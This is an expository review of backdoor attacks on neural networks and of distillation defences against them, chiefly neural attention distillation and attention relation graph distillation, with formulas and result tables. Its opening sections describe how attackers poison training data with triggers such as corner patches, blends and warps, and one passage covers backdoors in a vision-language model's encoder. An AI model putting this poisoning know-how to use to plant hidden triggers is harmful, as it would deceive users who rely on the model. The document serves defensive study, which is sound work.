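# Knowledge and attention distillation for removing backdoors from neural networks

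## Backdoored networks, knowledge distillation and three views of how they interact

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained neural network. The network behaves as its user expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it produces an output that an attacker chose in advance. A trigger can be a small patch in an image or a rare word in a sentence. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture a label from a fixed list.

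Knowledge distillation is a training method in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. Engineers developed it to compress large models into small ones. Security researchers later used it against backdoors, reasoning that a student might copy what is useful in a poisoned network without copying the backdoor. Other researchers have found that students can inherit the backdoor too. Much of the disagreement is about conditions: how good the teacher is, which inputs the student trains on, and what it copies.

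### Planting a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through the training data. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. An attacker could stamp a 3×3 grey-and-white checkerboard in the bottom right corner of 5,000 of them and change their labels to "aeroplane". Any network trained on this set in the normal way would then learn the backdoor. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) put a corner checkerboard of this kind in 10% of the training data. The resulting network gave the attacker's label to every triggered test image and still classified 85.65% of clean images correctly.

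Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, write the attacker's aim as the sum of two losses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(f(x),\,y) + L(f(x+\delta),\,t)\,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x$ an image with true label $y$, $\delta$ the trigger, $t$ the target label and $L$ the usual classification loss. The first term trains the network to classify clean images correctly, and the second trains it to assign the target label to triggered images. The two terms hardly conflict, since the checkerboard almost never occurs in a clean photograph.

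*BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, introduced the first attacks of this kind. They first used a single bright pixel in the corner of handwritten digits as the trigger, and tried all 90 ways of making a network misclassify one digit as another. The poisoned networks' error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an unpoisoned network, and they missed the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered digits. The group then poisoned a detector of US traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector classified about 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

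Gu and colleagues also found that, in a traffic-sign network, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that still works on a spatial grid) fired only when the trigger was present. When they retrained the layers after that one on clean Swedish signs, the same neurons still responded to the trigger, and the new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones. At least in this case, the backdoor was tied to identifiable neurons, and retraining other layers on clean data did not remove it.

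### Changed labels and clean labels

The checkerboard recipe has a weakness: anyone who looks at the frog labelled as an aeroplane can see the mistake. Researchers call attacks that mislabel images in this way dirty-label or poisoned-label attacks. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) defines a clean-label attack as one in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged.

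*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) showed that changed labels can expose poisoned images. Turner and colleagues hid 100 such images in a training set of 50,000, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 clean images, and inspected the images whose labels the classifier rated least likely. The top 300 included about 20 of the poisoned ones. But the attack works poorly when restricted to correctly labelled images. Even at 25% poisoning, it passed 50% success for only one of the target classes, since a network that can recognise an aeroplane by its wings doesn't need to learn the checkerboard trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore altered each image slightly, so that a person still saw an aeroplane but a network struggled to, and the trigger became the easiest cue available.

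Clean-label attacks are stealthier than attacks that change labels, but they require corrupting a much larger fraction of the samples. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) targeted the digit 4 and reached a success rate of 23% when they altered a fifth of the 4s and 69% when they altered two fifths. Attackers can't alter too many, however, because if nearly every 4 carries the signal, the network comes to depend on it and fails on plain 4s, which gives the attack away.

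Seven attacks recur in tests of distillation:

- BadNets stamps a fixed patch on the image, usually in a corner, and changes the label.
- Trojan, from Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, starts with a network that someone else has trained. The attacker computes a trigger that strongly excites a few internal neurons, then retrains the later layers to tie those neurons to the target label, with no need for the original data.
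- Blend, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixes a pattern into the picture at partial transparency and changes the label. About 50 poisoned samples in a face-recognition set of some 600,000 gave a success rate above 90%.
- SIG, the attack of Barni and colleagues, adds faint sinusoidal stripes to images of the target class and keeps their labels.
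- The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, which other papers also call clean-label or CL, combines hard-to-recognise images with a corner pattern.
- Refool, from Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, overlays a reflection on images of the target class, as if the photographer had stood behind glass, and keeps their labels.
- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the image with a small, smooth warp and changes the label. People asked to tell warped images from clean ones were wrong 28% of the time, against 3% to 8% for four earlier triggers.

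These triggers differ in ways that matter to a defence. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes local triggers, which change a few pixels, from global ones such as Blend, SIG and WaNet, which change most of the image. It also distinguishes static triggers, which are identical in every image, from dynamic ones, which depend on the image. A method that looks for a suspicious spot can find one in a BadNets image but not in a warped image, which has none.

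### The defender's position, and three measures

In most of this work, the defender has received a trained network from a source that may be hostile, either a contractor who trained it or a public repository. This is common. Dunnett and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used weights from third parties. Checking the network's accuracy on held-out images does not reveal a well-made backdoor. The defender can read and change the network's weights and has a small set of clean images, but has no poisoned examples and does not know the trigger.

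Li and colleagues give their defender 5% of the clean training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Networks they trained from scratch on those images reached only 61% to 65% accuracy, compared with 85.65% for the poisoned network. Repairing the poisoned network is therefore more attractive than replacing it, because it holds knowledge that the defender has too little data to rebuild. Hong and colleagues consider a defender who has the network but no data.

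Researchers judge a repair mainly by two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the network gives the attacker's output. Turner and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\big[f(\tau(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\big],$$

where $\tau$ applies the trigger to an image. The condition $y \neq t$ leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway. Without it, a perfect network with no backdoor would score 10% on a balanced ten-class test, merely by recognising aeroplanes. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of ordinary, trigger-free inputs that the network classifies correctly. Neither number means much alone: a ruined network that answers "frog" to everything has an ASR of zero and an ACC of 10%.

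The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without a trigger on which the model still gives the attacker's output. It shows whether ordinary inputs also activate the backdoor, which ASR cannot show.

### How distillation works

The standard form of distillation comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each class. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

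$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and higher values flatten the distribution. Suppose a teacher is given a picture of a car and outputs logits of 4 for "car", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "carrot". At temperature 1 the probabilities are about (0.94, 0.05, 0.02), and at temperature 4 they are about (0.54, 0.26, 0.20). An ordinary training label would be (1, 0, 0), which treats "lorry" and "carrot" as equally wrong, whereas the teacher's output ranks "lorry" above "carrot". Hinton and colleagues argue that such rankings among wrong answers contain much of what a network has learned about how to generalise.

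The student trains to bring its own probabilities $q$ close to the teacher's $p$. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

When correct labels are available, Hinton and colleagues add the ordinary classification loss with a lower weight. With $\lambda$ as the weight on imitation, the whole loss is

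$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, T^2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(T)}\,\|\,q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\lambda)\, L\big(q^{(1)}, y\big),$$

where the superscripts give the temperature. The factor $T^2$ is there because the gradients of the first term, the signals that adjust the student, shrink in proportion to $1/T^2$. Only the second term needs labels.

The teacher ranks the classes in the same order at every temperature, but a higher temperature gives that ranking more weight in training. For each student logit, the gradient of the imitation term (after the $T^2$ correction) is $T(q_i - p_i)$. If an untrained student gives each of the three classes a probability of one third, the gradients at temperature 1 are 0.29 for the "lorry" logit and 0.32 for the "carrot" logit, so training pushes both down almost equally. At temperature 4 the gradients are 0.31 and 0.53, so training pushes "carrot" down much more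 than "lorry".

On handwritten digits, a small student network made 146 test errors after ordinary training and 74 when it also learned to match a larger teacher network, which itself made 67. The student also picked up the teacher's behaviour on a kind of input it had never seen. When Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, it still classified 877 of the 1,010 test 3s correctly, and 98.6% of them after they raised a single bias term.

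Matching probabilities is called output-based, or response-based, distillation. *Integrating Knowledge Distillation Methods* (2026) distinguishes it from feature-based distillation, in which the student also matches the teacher's intermediate layers, and relation-based distillation, in which the student preserves how the teacher relates one sample to another. Features carry information that never reaches the output, so matching them could either help or hinder removing a backdoor.

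Distillation is more complicated for language models because they generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes the options. In logit distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's full probability distribution over possible next tokens at every position. Sequence distillation requires less access to the teacher because the student trains only on the text of the teacher's responses, without seeing any probabilities.

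If those texts come from the teacher or from a fixed collection, the student is trained only to continue text it did not generate. In use it must continue its own text, and one early error can lead to contexts its training did not cover. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from imitation learning in which small errors compound, so that total error grows with the square of the sequence length. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate text during training, while the teacher supplies its probabilities along that text. Some on-policy methods also reverse the divergence, to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$. The forward divergence pushes the student to cover everything to which the teacher gives high probability, while the reverse penalises it for putting probability where the teacher puts little.

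### Three views

All these methods train a student on a chosen set of inputs, and a backdoor is behaviour on inputs the defender does not have. Clean data would filter out any backdoor if students learned only the teacher's behaviour on their training examples. The student that recognised 3s without being trained on any is a reason not to assume this. However, a 3 shares curves and strokes with other digits, while a checkerboard in the corner shares much less with a clean photograph.

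One group of researchers keeps the poisoned network, fine-tunes (further trains) a copy of it on the small clean set, and aligns the original's internals with the copy's. Li and colleagues' neural attention distillation uses the copy as the teacher and the original as the student, in the hope that the original will learn the copy's weaker response to the trigger.

Other defences use the poisoned network itself as the teacher and distil its outputs into a student with some or all of its weights re-initialised, which erases whatever those weights stored. The student relearns the task from the teacher's outputs on clean images, which can be unlabelled. With no triggers in the data, it should have little opportunity to relearn the backdoor.

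The opposing view is that backdoors can spread through distillation, often to people who only wanted a smaller model and never suspected the teacher. Hong and colleagues take this view, having found backdoors that survived distillation when synthetic or unrelated images replaced the original training data.

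## The case for aligning attention maps with a fine-tuned teacher

Li and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned networks on 2,500 clean images, which cut the average attack success rate (ASR) across six attacks from 99.04% to 37.36%. When they used networks fine-tuned this way as teachers for neural attention distillation, the students' average ASR fell to 7.22%. It is odd that the students ended up cleaner than their teachers, since they never saw a trigger during the repair.

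### The method

The defender copies the poisoned network, fine-tunes the copy on the clean images for ten epochs (passes through the data), and freezes the copy's weights. The defender then trains the original network on the same images with their correct labels, while penalising any difference between its attention maps and the copy's. Finally, the defender discards the copy and keeps the repaired original.

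Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, introduced this kind of map matching as a way to train small networks. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of $C$ channels, each of which is a grid of $H \times W$ activations. Zagoruyko and Komodakis assumed that the size of an activation indicates how much that neuron matters for the input at hand. Squaring the activations and adding them up over the channels then gives a single grid, which shows where in the picture the layer responds most:

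$$A(F)_{h,w} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} |F_{c,h,w}|^2$$

In a network trained on faces, attention maps from the middle layers were brightest around the eyes, nose and lips, while maps from the top layers covered the whole face. These maps are unrelated to the attention mechanism in transformers. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 had an error of 8.77% when trained alone and 7.93% when it also learned to match the attention maps of a wider network.

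Li and colleagues measure the gap between teacher $T$ and student $S$ at layer $l$ as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NAD}}^{\,l} = \left\| \frac{A(F_T^l)}{\|A(F_T^l)\|_2} - \frac{A(F_S^l)}{\|A(F_S^l)\|_2} \right\|_2,$$

where the double bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length, with each map written out as one long vector. Dividing a map by its length removes the overall strength of the response and leaves only its pattern. Both papers stress that training depends on this step. Map values are never negative, so the distance runs from 0 for identical patterns to $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, for patterns that don't overlap at all.

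The student then trains on the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(F_S(x),y) + \beta \sum_{l=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NAD}}^{\,l}(x)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean set and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which keeps the student accurate. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours matching the student's maps to the teacher's. Li and colleagues used WRN-16-1, a 16-layer residual network whose main layers form three groups. They compared maps at the end of each group, so $K = 3$. Training started at a learning rate of 0.1, which they divided by ten after every two epochs.

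A layer with four positions can show what the alignment term does. Suppose that on a clean image the student responds very strongly in the lower right, where the attacker placed the checkerboard, while the teacher responds mainly in the upper half. The table gives both maps and the gradient of the distance between them with respect to each value in the student's.

| Position | Student map | Teacher map | Student, normalised | Teacher, normalised | Gradient |
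|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 1 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.66 | −0.022 |
| Upper right | 1 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.66 | −0.022 |
| Lower left | 2 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.26 | −0.008 |
| Lower right | 25 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.26 | +0.002 |

The student's map has length $\sqrt{631} \approx 25.1$ and the teacher's has length $\sqrt{58} \approx 7.6$. The distance between the normalised maps is about 1.15, close to the maximum. Training moves each value against the sign of its gradient, so it pushes the lower right down and the other three up. It even raises the lower left, where both maps have a 2, because 2 is a much smaller share of the student's total. Since only proportions count, the student can reduce this term either by responding less to the corner or by responding more to the rest of the picture.

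Training adjusts activations rather than map values. For channel $c$ at position $j$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NAD}}}{\partial F_{c,j}} = 2F_{c,j}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NAD}}}{\partial A_j}.$$

At each position, a channel's gradient is therefore its activation multiplied by a factor that all the channels share. In the lower right, a neuron with an activation of 4 has a gradient of about 0.019, and one with an activation of 0.3 has a gradient of about 0.0015.

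### Results against six attacks

Li and colleagues poisoned a separate network for each attack, five on CIFAR-10 and one (Refool) on GTSRB, a German traffic sign dataset. They poisoned 5% to 10% of the training images. Every repair could use the same 5% of clean data. They compared their method with fine-tuning, fine-pruning and mode connectivity repair (MCR). Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images barely activate, then fine-tunes what is left. MCR trains a path through weight space between two networks and takes a network from partway along it. The columns between the two "before" columns give the ASR after each repair, and all figures are percentages.

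| Attack | ASR before | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | MCR | Attention distillation | ACC before | ACC after attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 17.18 | 99.73 | 4.65 | 4.77 | 85.65 | 81.17 |
| Trojan | 100 | 71.76 | 41.00 | 41.25 | 19.63 | 81.24 | 79.16 |
| Blend | 99.97 | 36.60 | 93.62 | 64.33 | 4.04 | 84.95 | 81.68 |
| CL | 99.21 | 75.08 | 29.88 | 32.95 | 9.18 | 82.43 | 80.34 |
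| SIG | 99.91 | 9.18 | 74.26 | 1.62 | 2.52 | 84.36 | 81.95 |
| Refool | 95.16 | 14.38 | 63.49 | 8.76 | 3.18 | 82.38 | 80.73 |
| Average | 99.04 | 37.36 | 67.00 | 25.59 | 7.22 | 83.50 | 80.83 |

Attention distillation did best against four of the attacks, and MCR was slightly ahead on BadNets and SIG. The BadNets lead means little, because the same paper gives attention distillation's ASR on that attack as 3.81% in other comparisons. The gaps on Blend and CL are far too large for such variation to explain. Trojan was the hardest backdoor to remove, and almost a fifth of its triggered images still received the attacker's label.

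Accuracy fell only slightly, by under three points on average. However, the networks were not strong to begin with. Zagoruyko and Komodakis reached 91.2% on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and no poisoning. The loss might be different for a better-trained network, which has more accuracy to lose.

The result also depends on how much clean data the defender has. With 1% of the training set, or 500 images, attention distillation left an average ASR of 35.93% and lowered accuracy by 4.69 points, about as good a result as plain fine-tuning achieved with 2,500 images. With 20%, both attention distillation and MCR brought the ASR close to zero, while the ASR after fine-tuning was about ten points higher.

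Li and colleagues also checked whether data augmentation could account for the improvement. All the fine-tuning in the main comparison included random crops, flips and Cutout, which masks a square of each image. They suspected that the black edges left by cropping look enough like the checkerboard trigger to help the network unlearn it. Plain fine-tuning used the same augmentation as their method, so augmentation can't explain the gap between the two. Augmentation alone was also unreliable. Cutout with small patches left an average ASR of 59.80%, and Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, left 69.69%. Cutout alone left SIG at 99.95%, although fine-tuning with the full set of augmentations had reduced it to 9.18%. The success of fine-tuning evidently varies a great deal with its settings, which matters for a method that relies on a fine-tuned teacher.

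A more demanding comparison was with a defender who knows the trigger and can stamp it on clean images, keep the correct labels and retrain. This cut the attack success rate of BadNets to 3.91%, about level with attention distillation, but that of CL only to 25.23%, against 9.18% for attention distillation. The gap on CL is surprising because attention distillation has no access to the trigger. Li and colleagues suggest that such retraining can repair a backdoor that only a few neurons carry, but not one planted with the adversarial noise that CL adds to its images.

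They tested two further kinds of attack. In an all-target attack, the trigger shifts every class to the next one along, so there is no single target label. The method reduced its success rate from 79% to 9.7%. The second attack was designed to evade the defence. Most objects in CIFAR-10 sit in the middle of the picture, so they moved the checkerboard to the centre, where a strong response would look normal, and tried it at four levels of brightness. Fine-tuning left an ASR between 7.51% and 12.65% for the three fainter versions and 90.77% for the brightest. Attention distillation brought all four below 6%.

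This was a mild test, however, because the attacker changed only the trigger's position and brightness and trained the network in the ordinary way. An attacker who controls the training could also shape the network's attention maps on clean images so that alignment has little to correct. Li and colleagues left more advanced adaptive attacks to future work.

### Which teachers work

In the standard setup, a fine-tuned copy of the poisoned network teaches the original. Li and colleagues tried other pairings to see how much the teacher matters. The attack success rate fell only slightly when the poisoned network taught its fine-tuned copy, but fell sharply when one fine-tuned network taught another. Penalizing differences between attention maps is therefore not enough by itself, and the teacher needs to be at least partly clean.

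The teacher doesn't need to come from the poisoned network. Li and colleagues also trained teachers from scratch on the 2,500 clean images, and using these reduced the average ASR by more than 80%. They worked better than fine-tuned teachers against the Trojan attack. A teacher trained this way has no backdoor to pass on because it was never trained on triggers, but it has also learned much less about the task.

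Against BadNets, the group compared five teachers trained from scratch, with depths from 10 to 40 layers and two widths. The students were far more accurate than these weak teachers, with accuracies between 74.53% and 79.07%, and their ASR ended between 2.95% and 4.68%. The teacher with the same architecture as the student was the least accurate of the five and produced the least accurate student. The fine-tuned teacher's student was more accurate than all five of these students, at 81.17%.

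With more clean data (20%), teachers trained from scratch gave an ASR 0.15 points lower than fine-tuned teachers did, but also an accuracy 2.5 points lower. Li and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning is still the better choice at that level. This seems right as long as fine-tuning weakens the backdoor. If it doesn't, a defender may prefer a less accurate teacher without a backdoor to an accurate one that still has it, as the Trojan result suggests.

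In runs of 20 epochs, the students began to overfit to their teachers, which were only partly clean. Li and colleagues recommend stopping once accuracy on held-out clean images stops improving, at around the fifth epoch. This rule is practical because a defender can measure clean accuracy, but it doesn't directly track the backdoor. Repeating the procedure for up to five rounds didn't lower the ASR further, and in some cases the ASR rose by about 2 points.

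### Why training on clean images changes the response to triggers

Both terms of the loss use only clean images. If the neurons that carry the backdoor are inactive on those images, neither term can correct them. This is plausible, since Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network had groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present.

Li and colleagues give two reasons for aligning attention maps. First, fine-tuning has already suppressed the teacher's response to the trigger and strengthened its ordinary responses, and matching the maps passes both changes on to the student. Second, an attention map adds up all the channels, so its gradient can reach backdoor neurons even when clean images don't activate them. They argue that raw activations lack this advantage. Aligning raw activations instead of maps left the BadNets attack with a success rate of 98.44%.

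The first part fits BadNets well but not CL. On images with the BadNets trigger, the fine-tuned network's deepest attention map gives almost no weight to the corner with the checkerboard, so the student has a weaker response to copy. On CL, the fine-tuned network still concentrates on the trigger and has an ASR of 75.08%, yet the student ended at 9.18%. If the student had copied the teacher faithfully, it would have a backdoor of similar strength.

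The chain rule above shows that the second part can't be literally true. The gradient on an activation is proportional to the activation itself, so a neuron that is inactive on every clean image gets no gradient from the alignment term. A weakly active neuron gets a small gradient, whose direction depends on the total response at its position. The argument therefore works only for backdoor neurons that clean images activate at least a little. Li and colleagues describe these neurons as activated weakly, if at all.

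The numerical example has the same limitation, because the student in it already responded strongly in the lower right on a clean image. If its map were (5, 5, 2, 3) instead, against the same teacher map of (5, 5, 2, 2), the distance would be only 0.12. The two networks could have almost identical maps on clean images and still respond very differently to a checkerboard.

Clean images could weaken a backdoor in another way, even if the student learns nothing about triggers from the teacher. The trigger's signal has to pass through early layers that the network also uses for ordinary images. If training changes those layers substantially, it can disturb the inputs that the backdoor neurons depend on. Further training on clean images then restores the network's ordinary abilities but not the backdoor, because the images contain nothing that would rebuild it.

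Some of Li and colleagues' measurements are consistent with it. In one run against BadNets, the student's accuracy dropped from 85.86% to 47.25% after the first epoch, while its ASR dropped to 1.36%. By the fifth epoch, accuracy had recovered to 81.55% and the ASR was 4.21%. The high learning rate probably caused some of this disruption but not all of it, since accuracy after the first epoch was 68.81% in a run that differed only in using absolute values instead of squares to build the attention maps.

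Disruption alone does not fully explain these results either. When the poisoned network taught its fine-tuned copy, the two sets of maps started just as far apart as in the standard pairing, but the ASR hardly fell. The direction of the pull evidently matters, and a combined account seems most plausible to me only if the teacher supplies that direction.

Early in training, the student's weights move far from the poisoned solution and its attention maps become somewhat cleaner. The defender stops before the student has copied the rest of the teacher's backdoor. This would also explain why longer runs are risky.

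This argument requires fine-tuning to change the teacher enough to be useful, and it doesn't always do so. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a larger network poisoned with Blend on 5% clean data for 100 epochs. The attack success rate fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. In the last convolutional layer, the size of each neuron's weights hardly changed. The gradients were small throughout, and no larger for the neurons that responded most to the trigger. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the network already fitting clean images well, so training with cross-entropy changes it little.

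The alignment term can get around this problem because it penalises differences between the maps even when the student classifies every image correctly. But if fine-tuning has barely changed the teacher, there is hardly any difference to penalise. The learning rate may matter here. Li and colleagues started at 0.1, while Zhu and colleagues used 0.01 in their comparison of defences.

*Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) offers a different intuition, that the method can erase a backdoor when the network represents the trigger separately from the features of clean images. Separation would make it easier to remove the backdoor without harming performance on clean images. If the separation were complete, though, training on clean images would not directly change the backdoor neurons. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through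 Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) found that neurons tied to the backdoor still respond to the trigger in networks repaired by this and other methods, which suggests that the backdoor is dormant rather than erased.

### Choosing β without knowing the attack

The most serious objection to the original results is that Li and colleagues set $\beta$ separately for each attack. A real defender doesn't know which attack was used, or whether there was one, and can't measure the ASR without having the trigger. The paper refers readers to a table of settings, but that table lists no values of $\beta$. For the attack with the trigger in the centre, the group used 10,000 against the three fainter versions and 20,000 against the brightest, a choice that requires knowing how bright the trigger is.

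This problem didn't arise in the original use of attention maps. Zagoruyko and Komodakis set $\beta$ to 1,000 divided by the product of the number of positions in the map and the number of images in a batch, which came to about 0.1. They cared only about accuracy, which anyone with labelled images can check. A defender has to trade accuracy against removing the backdoor, but can measure only accuracy.

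Li and colleagues respond with a rule that uses only clean accuracy: the defender raises $\beta$ until accuracy falls below an acceptable level. The rule favors the largest $\beta$ that keeps accuracy acceptable because, in their experiments, a larger $\beta$ always weakened the backdoor further. At $\beta = 50{,}000$, however, the repaired network lost more than half of its accuracy.

The rule gives the defender a usable and sensible way to choose $\beta$ based on how much accuracy they are willing to lose. It depends on the ASR continuing to fall as $\beta$ rises, which the group observed for six attacks on one small architecture. It also doesn't show whether the repair has worked, because a defender willing to lose three points of accuracy will stop there whether the ASR is 4% or 40%. Li and colleagues don't report choosing the values behind their main results in this way, so those results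 show what the method can do with a well-chosen $\beta$ rather than what a defender following the rule would get.

Choosing $\beta$ remains difficult in later implementations. BackdoorBench's *defense.nad*, part of a widely used toolkit for comparing attacks and defences, takes three values of $\beta$, one per layer, where the original formula has one. *Follow My Eyes* (2026), which plants backdoors in models that predict where a person will look in an image, uses 10,000 because that value gave the strongest mitigation while preserving performance on clean inputs. Only someone who can trigger the backdoor can tell which value mitigates it most.

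The 2023 comparison by Zhu and colleagues gives some idea of how attention distillation performs without tuning for each attack. With the toolkit's default settings, it left an average ASR of 23.69% across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, against 38.81% for fine-tuning. The networks and several of the attacks differed from those in the original experiments, so $\beta$ can't explain the whole increase from 7.22%. Attention distillation still beat the fine-tuning used to produce its teacher, but by much less than in the original experiments.

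Other groups have also reported weaker results. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, found that fine-tuning, fine-pruning and attention distillation all cleared BadNets but between them succeeded in only 1 of 69 attempts on four other attacks. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) adapted attention distillation to the image encoder of a vision-language model, where the ASR fell only from 92.00% to 89.33%. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, had earlier attributed the remaining ASR to the fact that the method compares attention maps one layer at a time, without accounting for how the maps relate to each other.

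## Extensions that align relations between layers

Xia and colleagues thought attention distillation failed to capture how a network's response changes from one layer to the next. A student can come fairly close to its teacher at each layer and still get those changes wrong. Xia and colleagues expect this to matter most when clean data is scarce, because a few images give only a rough idea of what each attention map should look like.

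Attention relation graph distillation (ARGD) keeps the fine-tuned teacher and the small clean set, but it also requires the student to reproduce the relations between the teacher's layers.

### Building and matching the graph

For each image, ARGD represents a network as a graph whose nodes are attention maps. Xia and colleagues compute each map as Li and colleagues do, but average over the channels instead of summing. WRN-16-1 has three groups of layers, so its graph has three nodes and three edges, one for each pair of maps.

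An edge records how far apart two maps are. Maps usually shrink as a network gets deeper, so the defender first resizes the two to the same dimensions, an operation written $\Gamma$. With $T^i$ as the map at layer $i$, the edge is

$$E^{ij} = \left\|\Gamma(T^i) - \Gamma(T^j)\right\|_2.$$

The student then trains on three alignment losses. The node loss is the basic attention loss, averaged over the $k$ maps. The edge loss is the average squared difference between the teacher's edges and the student's:

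$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{edge}} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(E_T^{ij} - E_S^{ij}\right)^2$$

The edge loss can distinguish between students that layer-by-layer matching penalises equally. Suppose each map were a single number, and the teacher had 0.6 at its first layer and 0.2 at its second, so that the edge is 0.4. A student with 0.7 and 0.3 and another with 0.7 and 0.1 are both off by 0.1 at each layer, so layer-by-layer matching penalises them equally. The edge loss penalises only the second student, because its edge is 0.6, while the first student's is still 0.4.

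A student that reproduced every teacher map exactly would also have the right edges, so the edge loss doesn't set a new goal. It can help only because matching is never exact, and it steers the student towards errors that are consistent across layers. Unlike the node loss, the published edge formula uses the maps without normalising them, so it depends on the overall strength of the activations as well as their pattern.

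The third loss lets one student layer learn from several teacher layers. The defender shrinks each map to a fixed size and passes it through a learned linear layer and an activation function, which gives a short vector called an embedding, $R$. A learned matrix $w_q$ then scores how closely student layer $p$ is related to teacher layer $q$, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

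$$\beta_{pq} = \operatorname{softmax}_q\!\left(R_S^{p\top} w_q R_T^q\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{emb}} = \sum_{p=1}^{k}\sum_{q=1}^{k}\beta_{pq}\left\|\Gamma(T_T^q) - \Gamma(T_S^p)\right\|_2$$

If the weights for the student's second layer were 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, training would pull that layer mostly towards the teacher's second layer and a little towards the other two. This goal differs from ordinary matching, since a student whose maps matched the teacher's at every layer could still have a positive loss. But if training also adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, the easiest solution is to put all the weight on the teacher map that is already closest. That will often be the map at the same layer, in which case the method reduces to ordinary matching.

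Xia and colleagues add the three losses to the usual cross-entropy loss, all with equal weight, so the defender has no $\beta$ to choose.

### How much the relations help

Xia and colleagues tested ARGD on CIFAR-10 with 5% clean data against the six types of attack that Li and colleagues used. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | ASR before | Fine-tuning | Attention distillation | ARGD | ACC, attention distillation | ACC, ARGD |
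|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 4.56 | 3.29 | 2.10 | 77.98 | 79.81 |
| Trojan | 99.81 | 3.57 | 2.91 | 1.97 | 77.03 | 79.60 |
| Blend | 79.42 | 3.08 | 2.33 | 0.12 | 79.09 | 80.47 |
| SIG | 99.98 | 9.12 | 11.78 | 1.83 | 79.63 | 80.56 |
| CL | 45.94 | 11.42 | 9.56 | 5.32 | 79.66 | 80.18 |
| Refool | 100 | 5.96 | 4.02 | 3.12 | 80.87 | 81.67 |

The ARGD paper reports an average ASR of 5.70% for attention distillation and 2.41% for ARGD, with average accuracies of 79.04% and 80.38%. The ASR reduction of up to 94.85% given in the abstract is relative and comes from the Blend attack, where the ASR fell from 2.33% to 0.12%, or by 2.21 percentage points. The accuracy gain of up to 3.23% is also relative and amounts to 2.57 points, on the Trojan attack.

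About half of the average improvement comes from SIG, the one attack on which attention distillation did worse than plain fine-tuning. On BadNets, Trojan and Refool, the two methods differ by about a point, and the table doesn't show the spread over repeated runs. Fine-tuning had already brought the average ASR down to 6.29%, far below the 37.36% that Li and colleagues found, so the experiment left little room for any method to do much better.

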